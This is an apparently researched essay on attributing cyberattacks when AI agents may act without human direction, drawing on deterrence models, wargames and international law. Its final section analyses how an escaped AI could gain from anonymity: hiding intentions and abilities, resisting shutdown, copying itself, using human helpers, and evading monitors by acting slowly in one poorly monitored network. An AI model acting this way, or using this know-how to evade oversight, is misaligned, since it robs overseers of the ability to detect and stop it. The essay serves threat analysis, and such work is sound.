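The teenagers are not known to have wanted to frame anyone. Iraq was suspected because it had a motive, the timing fitted and the traffic came from the right region. An undirected agent working through a hijacked computer could leave investigators with the same clues. But only the first steps on the list occurred in this case. The intruders copied data and broke nothing, so there was little to retaliate for, and investigators found them before the United States had used force against Iraq over the intrusions. The case shows that a tense moment can produce a wrong suspect and some hasty action, but it is poor evidence of what would have happened if people had died.

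### How uncertainty about the culprit affects deterrence

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of a state that can't be sure who attacked it. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees a signal, which represents all its evidence, including where the traffic came from and the style of any malicious code. One possible signal is "business as usual". The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

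The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where there was none. The Democratic National Committee made the third kind in 2018, when it told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The supposed hackers were testers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.

The defender gains *y* from retaliating against the guilty party and *y* − 1 from retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when *y* is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If *y* is 0.25, for example, it has to be more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty.

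A state gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. Even a state that does nothing might be wrongly punished, so a state attacks when *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. The cutoff is *x\** = Σ(*a* − *b*)*r*, summed over the possible signals. For each signal, *a* is the chance that it appears if this state attacks, *b* is the chance that it appears if nobody attacks, and *r* is the chance that the defender then retaliates against this state.

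The main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose a certain kind of evidence appears after 80% of State B's attacks and 20% of State A's. If the two attack equally often, the probability that B is responsible when this evidence appears is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, and a defender that requires 75% certainty retaliates. If A starts to attack twice as often, the probability for B falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The defender now holds back, so B can attack without fear of punishment even though the evidence its attacks leave is the same as before.

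Baliga and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before. Attacks don't keep increasing without limit, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks relative to the others. If all the states doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before.

### When better detection makes deterrence worse

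In the model, a defender can end up worse off by detecting more attacks. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. Later it detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi.

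| | Before the improvement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran detects | 67% | 100% |
| Saudi attacks that Iran detects | 67% | 67% |
| Chance that Israel is guilty when the evidence points to Israel | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia | 100% | 50% |
| Iran's response | Retaliates against the country the evidence points to | Never retaliates |
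| How often Israel attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |

Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia used to be conclusive. Once Israeli attacks also produce such evidence, Iran can no longer act on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, and as these become more common, Iran also loses confidence in evidence pointing to Israel.

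Monitoring software that finds many more AI-run intrusions without showing who is behind them could have a similar effect. In the model, better detection always helps if the defender can correctly identify the additional attackers it detects, or if it detects every attacker more often without getting worse at telling them apart. Reducing false alarms also always helps.

Better identification of attackers can also make attacks more likely. In another example, the United States learns that some North Korean attacks contain a snippet of code that nobody else uses. Finding the snippet makes the United States certain that North Korea is responsible, but without it, an alert that would once have justified retaliation looks more like a false alarm. North Korea takes advantage of this, and the probability that it attacks rises from 25% to 33%. AI agents' transcripts could have the same effect. If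 investigators got used to finding a state's orders in them, an attack with no transcript would start to look as if no state had ordered it, and a state could arrange to leave no transcript.

### Adding an attacker that retaliation can't deter

Deterrence works by influencing whoever is deciding whether to attack. When an AI agent attacks without human direction, no government has made that decision, and the agent may not take retaliation into account. Threats of retaliation might still make the companies that deploy agents more careful, but those companies can't stop an attack they don't know about.

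In the model, an undirected agent is an attacker that always gains more from attacking than it loses from retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity. The result about aggression then applies to the other attackers. Suppose States A and B attack equally often, undirected agents attack as often as B, and 20% of the agents' attacks leave the evidence that points to B. When that evidence appears, the probability that B is guilty falls from 80% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 67%. A defender that must be 75% sure before retaliating then stops retaliating, and B has less reason to hold back. Undirected agents could therefore lead to more attacks by states.

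This makes mistaken retaliation less likely, but only because the defender knows about the agents. A defender that had never considered them would still be 80% sure of B's guilt and would retaliate. It would expect to be wrong one time in five but would actually be wrong one time in three. In this case, overlooking a hypothesis, as Heuer warned against, is more dangerous than being uncertain.

A government can also announce in advance how it will retaliate. Baliga and colleagues find that such a commitment strengthens deterrence, but that the best policy may be to retaliate less after some attacks, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. Extra threats should target the adversaries most likely to be deterred by them, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that retaliating after every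 cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

All else being equal, the best state for a would-be catalyst to frame in the model is one that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the victim will readily believe that state is responsible. But a bad reputation can also protect the accused. After investigators traced spying campaigns in the 2000s to computers in China, the United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues think a key reason was the worry that someone else was hiding behind China's reputation.

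The game ends when the defender retaliates, so the model can't show whether an innocent state would hit back. It also assumes that the defender weighs the evidence correctly and that all the players know how good the defender's evidence is. Crisis exercises are less precise, but they put people in the defender's position.

### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

The US research organisation RAND ran an exercise on almost exactly this problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which began in spring 2025. The players, who included current and former US officials as well as analysts, filled 50 seats in all and played the president's senior national security advisers.

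In the first half of each two-hour run, the players faced a cyberattack that had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were still spreading.

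What the players wanted to do in the first half depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

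The players saw these responses as incompatible. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help shutting down infected networks. If an AI were responsible, blaming China would therefore do harm even without any fighting, because both countries would lose the cooperation they needed.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, cut off data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could do much of this on the first day without naming a culprit. The players also asked for a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. That channel would have to be in place before the crisis.

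Uncertainty didn't always make them cautious, because not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive and preventive action. An undirected agent that kept attacking would keep up that pressure. The scenario allowed a week for attribution, which might be optimistic, since OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to connect their evidence in July 2026 even though they were cooperating.

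Smith and colleagues describe how players thought a government should respond to each suspect, but don't count how many players would have acted on a particular suspicion. The exercise therefore shows how much the response depends on attribution, but not how often a real government would blame the wrong suspect and attack.

### Three games with a state behind the attack

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran three games in which senior experts played members of the US cabinet, and varied the strength of the evidence. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) describes the games.

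| Scenario | Harm | Confidence in the attribution | Players' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia renews its offensive in Ukraine as the US power grid fails in winter | Millions without heat; a few indirect deaths | Very low; security companies disagree | Hesitation, with some players ready to accuse Russia anyway |
| China quarantines Taiwan as someone poisons Chicago's water | Thousands ill, some deaths | Low | Debate about a limited cyber response; most attention on Taiwan |
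| Fighting resumes in the Middle East and an attack breaches the Hoover Dam | Thousands of deaths | High; intelligence agencies blame Iran | Immediate calls for military strikes |

Doubt about who had attacked slowed the players in the Russia and China games. One complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". In the Russia game, players also worried that allies would not support the use of force without better evidence. Those playing the heads of the cyber agencies said a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare.

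The games can't establish that uncertainty prevents escalation. The Iran scenario had the best evidence, by far the most deaths and the weakest opponent, and any of these could explain the call for strikes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want to run more games that vary one factor at a time. Every scenario also had a state behind the attack, so no player could mistakenly blame a state for something an AI had done by itself.

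The China game is still worrying. Harding and colleagues observe that Beijing's move against Taiwan seemed to reduce players' doubts about who had poisoned the water. Some still wanted to wait, but others let the crisis make up for missing evidence. If an undirected AI agent had damaged the water plant that week, players would have suspected China much as they did in the game. Most players in all three games also thought that only the results of an attack mattered, not the attacker's intent. That view would work against a state trying to explain that one of its companies' agents had caused the deaths by accident.

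A more recent exercise shows that little damage is needed to cause such a crisis. In July 2026, members of two US House committees played against an AI agent that represented Beijing in an imagined Taiwan crisis in 2027. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent's first attacks were concentrated on West Coast ports and delayed port operations by about three to five days. The delay was valuable to Beijing partly because American leaders would have to work out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or starting one. They would face the same question if an AI agent with no connection to Beijing had caused the delay.

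A crisis is dangerous because it makes several of the five steps more likely at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that in calm times a deadly AI-run intrusion has a 20% chance of being blamed on an innocent state. The chance that officials then become confident enough to act is 10%, that they use force is 10%, and that the accused state hits back is 30%. Multiplied together, these give a 0.06% chance of conflict. If a crisis raises them to 60%, 40%, 40% and 60%, the chance of conflict is almost 6%. The overall risk grows nearly a hundredfold, even though no single step becomes more than four times as likely.

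### Why states have usually held back

Governments have mostly answered cyberattacks with restraint, even when they knew who was responsible. NotPetya cost companies billions of dollars, but no state treated it as a reason for war. In *Defense through Offense*, her testimony to a US House committee, Harding (2026) complains that American responses have been "muted". She points to 2023, when a branch of Iran's armed forces attacked US water plants and security agencies warned that a Chinese group had infiltrated American power, water and port systems. She thinks both attracted little attention because they were cyberattacks.

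Several things encourage restraint. As War on the Rocks points out, cyber operations usually destroy less than conventional attacks, which makes them easier to absorb. Governments can respond with sanctions, indictments or operations of their own. They can also talk to each other, and the weeks that attribution takes give leaders time to calm down. A war between major powers would also do just as much harm whether a person or an AI carried out the intrusion.

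In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat directly with military force. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, and Israel knew who its enemy was.

The record of restraint offers only limited reassurance about AI, because it consists mostly of attacks that killed few people or none. The CSIS players became much more aggressive when thousands had died. Restraint also often depends on the accused state being able to stop the attacks. After a normal accusation, a government that wants to calm things down can order its hackers to pause, and the accuser can see that the attacks have ended. A government wrongly accused of controlling an undirected agent can't stop it this way, and the accuser may take continued attacks as a refusal.

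The United States declared in 2011 that it might use military means against a cyberattack, and in 2018 it extended the possibility to nuclear weapons. Harding wants Washington to go further and announce that it will assume destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure. She would have it retaliate for an adversary's whole pattern of behaviour instead of weighing each incident separately, but she also wants to keep crime separate from hostile action by states. The policy might well deter some states. However, an undirected agent that damaged a power station would not have the intent the policy assumed, and a state's earlier attacks would make it easier to blame that state wrongly for this one.

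### Nuclear command systems

One of the main reasons states show restraint is that they have time to investigate, but they might not have that time in a nuclear crisis. Missiles launched from Russia take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, while even the quickest attributions of cyberattacks have taken days.

Nuclear forces depend on satellites, radars and communication networks to warn of an attack and to pass on orders. Some of these also serve conventional forces, so an agent that broke into a military network to steal computing power could interfere with nuclear warning without anyone intending it. If a government lost part of its warning system during a confrontation, it might fear that the other side was blinding it before a first strike. It would then be under pressure to use its weapons before it lost them.

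In such a case the five steps could be reduced to two or three, without anyone having died. The opponent would be the obvious suspect, and officials might act on low confidence because they thought waiting was too dangerous. A state planning an attack on conventional forces has good reason to find out which networks carry nuclear traffic and avoid them. Criminals are less likely to know which networks those are, and an undirected agent might neither know nor take care to avoid them.

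There are good reasons to think this unlikely. Senior US officers have judged the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems fairly minimal, largely because the equipment is old and is connected to little else. Modernisation will add connections, which may weaken this protection. The systems have also had serious flaws before, such as a firewall gap in the 1990s that could have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. Still, losing one warning system is very different from detecting a missile, and officials could check other sensors before concluding that an attack was coming.

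There is also experimental evidence against panic. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used a wargame with 580 players to test whether uncertainty about cyber weapons leads to escalation or restraint, or whether certainty is more dangerous. Fear that the enemy had hacked their nuclear systems gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their own ability to hack the enemy's systems was more dangerous, because it led players to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Some players also responded to their vulnerability by automating launch decisions or handing them to lower-level commanders, which could make an accidental launch more likely.

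The game suggests that a mysterious intrusion is less likely to lead to nuclear war than it first appears, though a game can't reproduce the fear of a real nuclear crisis or prove that leaders would stay calm. The more plausible danger is that governments will run more operations in each other's military networks because agents make them inexpensive. Each new operation could touch the wrong system, and it makes an undirected agent found in the same place look more like the enemy's.

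### What international law says when no state gave the order

International law makes a state responsible for what its own agencies do and for what others do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The standard for control is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States did not control Nicaragua's Contra rebels closely enough to be responsible for all their abuses, although it had financed, trained and armed them. By that standard, an intrusion by a private company's AI agent is not an act of the company's home state just because the company is based there. The state could become responsible if it adopted the intrusion as its own, for instance by defending it and using the stolen data.

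The case is different when a government operates the undirected agent, because a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their instructions. It would be strange if the state could escape responsibility by giving the job to software. The test agent that pushed malicious code on GitHub in July 2026 belonged to the UK AI Security Institute, a part of the British government. Britain would have difficulty arguing that the agent's conduct was not attributable to the state, although it could still argue that the conduct had not violated any other state's rights. The rules on state responsibility refer to people and institutions, and no international court has yet decided how those rules apply to an AI agent.

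A state can also be at fault for an attack it didn't commit. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The ruling relied on a state's duty, which lawyers call due diligence, not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. This duty could apply to an attack by an AI agent even if investigators never found out who, if anyone, had sent the agent.

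A government that learned of an agent attacking a foreign hospital from a data centre on its territory would have a duty of due diligence to do what it reasonably could to stop the attack. It would not be in breach if those efforts failed. If it didn't know about the attack, it would probably not be in breach either, though some lawyers think it would be if it should have known. Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. UN member states endorsed a version of it in 2015 as a voluntary norm, and Britain and Israel have questioned whether it has become law.

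The developer's home state therefore has a fairly good excuse after a first incident. Australia directed its public complaint about the Medicare website at OpenAI, and there is no public evidence that the US government knew of the intrusion while it was happening. The agent may also have run on servers outside the country where its developer is headquartered. The country with the servers would then have the first duty to act, though the home state might have more influence over the company. But each disclosure makes the next intrusion easier to foresee. A government would have a weaker excuse if several of its largest companies had told it that their agents broke into foreign systems and it still required no precautions.

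Under international law, a state that retaliates bears the risk of misattribution. A victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts such as disabling another state's servers, but only against the state responsible and only to make it comply with its obligations. If the victim targets the wrong state, the countermeasure is generally unlawful even if the mistake was honest. Military force in self-defence requires an armed attack, and the state using force has to prove who carried out that attack. The United States failed to do so in a case about its destruction of Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The International Court of Justice found insufficient evidence that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine that the United States was responding to. The court ruled in 2003, about 15 years after the US strikes, so the prospect of losing in court is unlikely to restrain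 a government during a crisis.

Even if no state were responsible for an attack, the victim state could plead necessity. This plea can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided it doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of another state. A government might rely on it to disable a foreign data centre from which an agent was attacking its hospitals. It would be wise to call the other government first, because otherwise that government would discover an unexplained intrusion and start looking for someone to blame.

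## What anonymity is worth to an AI

A human attacker who stays anonymous avoids punishment. Nobody can jail an AI agent, and economic sanctions may not deter it, so the most likely benefit of anonymity to an AI is time. People who don't know what is attacking them may not shut down the right computers.

### Why an AI might gain more than a person

An AI agent lacks several things that expose human attackers. It has no body, so police can't wait for it to travel abroad and then arrest it. It has no colleagues who might inform on it. It has no nationality, so its language and working hours won't lead investigators to a country.

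An AI may have more to lose than a human attacker if it is identified. The twelve GRU officers charged in 2018 lost little beyond the freedom to travel, and their agency kept operating. An AI known to be acting on its own could lose the computers it runs on. Rival governments might cooperate to stop it, as players in RAND's exercise wanted to once they suspected a rogue AI. If those governments instead mistook the AI for one government's hackers, they would stay divided.

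Defenders who blame the wrong culprit will still fix the flaw, change the passwords and block the intruder's servers. The mistake helps an AI because they may not ask AI developers to search their records or look for other copies of the agent, and they may keep using the model that attacked them.

### What Bostrom, Karnofsky, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe

Three well-known works on dangerous AI include some form of concealment, but it isn't always anonymity. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover scenario that includes a phase of covert preparation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to. According to a blogger's summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), the AI may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it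 down. Once it is powerful enough, it carries out its plan openly. The programmers know which AI they are dealing with but are wrong about its goals, so better attribution of cyberattacks wouldn't necessarily correct their mistake.

Holden Karnofsky comes closer to the claim about anonymity in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks what would happen if AIs with roughly human abilities worked together against people. In an appendix that he calls speculative, the AIs recruit human allies to rent servers and acquire property. The property would officially belong to people, so the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. A single escaped AI might look like a group of people renting servers to run mathematical trading models. AIs might also stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing its work.

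Karnofsky expects some warning signs and doesn't assume the disguise would last. Once the AIs had a base of their own, people could see that they were seeking autonomy and gathering resources, but might not know how large the threat was. His AIs therefore need anonymity mainly while they are acquiring that base.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from a company called Galvanic and benefits greatly when humans are blamed for its attacks. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. Sable then starts a plague, and again nobody suspects an AI. According to SuperSummary's study guide of the same name as the book, the authorities arrest a researcher for creating the virus.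 Because people don't suspect Sable, they devote every specialised chip in the world to running a smaller version of it, which designs their treatments.

Sable also avoids attention by hiding its abilities. AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, but holds back because a proof would bring it "more attention than it wants".

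Kraus considers it unrealistic that nobody would suspect an AI, especially in a world with AI as capable as Sable. The events of 2026 partly support him, since Hugging Face recognised its intruder as an AI agent within days. But Hugging Face also regarded the agent as some attacker's tool. Investigators would probably recognise a real Sable as an AI, but they might assume that a human hacker was using it.

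Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on Sable's disguise. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on their If Anyone Builds It companion website, explains that they chose an "especially slow" scenario to make it easier to follow. They could plausibly have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have skipped the months of hidden expansion. Another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, adds that once a superhuman AI with alien preferences escapes, "it's too late". If they are right, identifying the AI after its escape would not save anyone, but if an escaped AI would still need months to become unstoppable, identifying it during that time could be decisive.

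### Computers, money and human helpers

The first argument against an AI having a special advantage in staying anonymous is that agents use much the same accounts and networks as people, as Chocron and colleagues observe. Even Sable needs a lot of equipment. According to SuperSummary, it steals its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, in an eight-terabyte file. Copying that file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 18 hours. Sable then runs on 2,000 specialised chips. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be $96,000 a day, or about $14 million for the first five months. Sable would have to either pay someone that money or deprive someone of the use of the chips.

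An AI that needs people also gives up the advantage of working without accomplices. It may need someone to pass an identity check, sign a lease or install machines. Sable and Karnofsky's AIs both use human helpers. A helper might become suspicious, steal the equipment or go to the police. Even helpers who don't know the AI's purpose could tell investigators what they bought and how they were paid.

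Identification can also harm an AI in a way that it can't harm a person. A developer that recognises its own model can run copies of it in a hundred test situations, watch what they do, and use the results to search for other copies of the escaped AI. The tests will be less informative if the AI has changed itself since escaping.

A large number of cases could help an AI stay anonymous more than any talent for hiding. To show how investigators might fall behind, Chocron and colleagues point to the official catalogue of software flaws, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew and it had to start choosing which entries to work on by risk. Cataloguing a flaw is much simpler than investigating an intrusion, so the comparison is loose. But if agents cause many more incidents,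 an AI could remain unidentified because nobody had time to investigate.

### Punishing an attacker or stopping it

Governments can use attribution to deter attacks, by threatening to punish whoever carries them out, and to respond to an attack, by finding its source and stopping it. Misattribution undermines deterrence only if the real attacker would have cared about the punishment.

An AI might want to keep running, since some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. But a threat to shut it down deters an attack only if the AI can avoid shutdown by behaving well. Suppose an escaped AI expects a 90% chance that people will shut it down if it does nothing hostile, and 95% if it attacks. Attacking adds only five percentage points to the risk. If the chance were 10% for a peaceful AI and still 95% for one that attacked, attacking would add 85 points, and the threat would be a much stronger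 deterrent. Governments would probably want to shut down any escaped AI they found, so they would have little left to threaten it with.

Defenders can often respond to an attack without knowing who is behind it, but they need to know where it is coming from or how it works. On 12 May 2017, the day the WannaCry worm broke out, a British researcher stopped most new infections by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading. It was another 33 days before the press reported that officials suspected North Korea. Hugging Face also contained its intruder before anyone knew whose it was.

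But a victim that expels an agent from its own network doesn't stop the agent elsewhere. OpenAI's test was still running six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. If an AI has copied itself, responders may have to find every copy that could restart the attack. If there are 20 copies and responders have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Responders' odds would be better if the copies communicated, because finding one could lead to the next. Their job would be much easier if all the copies used one provider's service, since the provider could stop them together.

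An attacker can also survive without anonymity. Some large botnets (networks of hijacked machines) have operated for years while police and security companies knew about them. One called Mozi collapsed in 2023 after somebody sent its machines a shutdown command. An escaped AI might have no such command, or might have removed it.

How early people detect an AI can matter more than whether they can identify it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Even after people had correctly identified an AI, it could therefore gain time while they decided whether the incident was serious enough to act on.

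### How activity increases the risk of exposure

An AI that does more gives people more chances to notice it. If each action has an independent chance *p* of being noticed, the chance that *n* actions all go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that someone notices at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Number of actions | Chance of notice if *p* is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of notice if *p* is 1 in 100,000 |
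|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 17,000 | 82% | 16% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Hugging Face's log of its intruder contained a little over 17,000 events. An agent that is ten times harder to notice can take about ten times as many actions at the same risk. Slowing down spreads the same number of actions over more time. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed, someone would notice the agent after 10,000 actions on average. An agent that acts once a second reaches that number in under three hours, while one that acts every ten minutes takes 69 days.

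The formula is a problem for any plan that uses a very large number of AIs. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If there were 300 million copies, and people had a one in ten million chance of catching each one misbehaving during the year, they would catch about 30. Karnofsky accepts that there would be scattered incidents but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. Companies kept deploying agents after the disclosures of 2026, which is consistent with his view. People could catch 30 agents, treat each as a separate malfunction and miss the plan that connected them.

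Monitoring software that misses an action once will probably miss it again, so real detections aren't independent. Suppose half of all networks have no useful monitoring, and the other half notice one action in 5,000. The average is still one in 10,000. But if an agent takes all 17,000 actions in one randomly chosen network, the chance that anyone notices falls from 82% to 48%. If it takes 1,000 actions in each of 17 networks, the chance is about 80%, because some of those networks will almost certainly have monitoring. An AI that stays in one poorly monitored network can therefore do far more unnoticed than one that spreads across many.

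Other kinds of dependence help defenders. Hugging Face's system raised the alarm by connecting several signals, none of which had to be conclusive alone. After a first alert, staff look harder, so the next action is easier to notice. Copies of the same agent may also behave alike, so a sign that exposes one can expose many.

Kraus suggests having cheap language models continuously review other AIs' memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. That should make each hostile action easier to notice, but the monitors might all overlook the same things, especially if they were copies of one model. Karnofsky raises the worse possibility that the AIs people rely on for help would side with the AIs causing the trouble, in which case adding more monitors would help very little.

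Noticing an action is also only the first step towards attribution. Suppose people notice one action in 10,000, investigate one in ten of those they notice, and find the source in a quarter of those investigations. The chance that a given action leads to the source is then one in 400,000. After 17,000 actions, there would be an 82% chance that someone had noticed something, but only about a 4% chance that investigators had found the source. After a million actions, the chance that they had found it would be 92%. People could therefore notice many of an AI's actions without identifying it, but probably not if it kept growing.

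### How much time different plans need

How long an AI would have to stay hidden depends on what it was trying to do.

| Plan | What people must not discover | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Quick theft or sabotage | How to stop the attack | Hours or days |
| Copying itself to other computers | Where the copies are | Days to make the copies; longer to keep them |
| Framing a state during a crisis | That the accusation is false | Days or weeks, until the victim retaliates |
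| Gathering money and computing power | That the accounts and machines serve an AI | Months |
| Making people depend on it | What it is really trying to do | Years |
| Openly resisting shutdown | Nothing | No time |

A quick attack needs little anonymity because ordinary investigations are too slow to interrupt it. In 1988 the Morris worm infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those on the internet, within a day. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed nine days to connect their evidence. An AI could finish a theft in that time without trying to hide. It would have to stay anonymous for much longer if it needed to keep using the computers it had attacked.

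To frame a state, an AI has to make the victim confident in a false answer, and an absence of evidence isn't enough for that. In a calm period, officials can wait for better evidence, so the false flag may have to survive months of investigation. In a crisis, it might need to last only until the victim fired. Even then, the AI might gain nothing, since a war could destroy the data centres and power stations it needed.

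Human spies have stayed hidden long enough to carry out a plan that takes months. In Mandiant's figures for 2025, the median time that spies stayed hidden was 122 days, and the SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for more than a year. But those spies mostly copied information, which the owners still had, while an AI that takes money or computing power takes something its owners may miss. It could earn money honestly and rent computers instead, but then it would have to keep up a false identity with banks and suppliers. Attribution probably matters most for plans that take months, because investigators would have time to find the AI and it would still depend on computers that people could switch off.

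Plans that take years depend less on anonymity than on hidden intentions. People know that they are using Sable's smaller version, and Sable needs them to keep trusting it until Sable redesigns itself, three years after leaving the laboratory. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could favour a restrained, covert approach because it can plan over far longer periods than people do. An AI that did nothing hostile while it waited would leave no attack to attribute, so developers would have to discover its aims by studying the model. But while the AI waits, its developer might replace it or a rival might overtake it. Within months of escaping, Sable is sabotaging other companies' AI projects to avoid being overtaken.

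An AI that people can't stop gains nothing from anonymity. The AI in Bostrom's scenario reaches that point when it begins to carry out its plan openly, and the AIs in Karnofsky's approach it when their base is strong enough that people hesitate to attack. Most of these scenarios include an earlier period in which people could have shut the AI down if they had known what it was doing. An AI that became that powerful within days, before leaving its developer's computers, might never need to hide from outside investigators.
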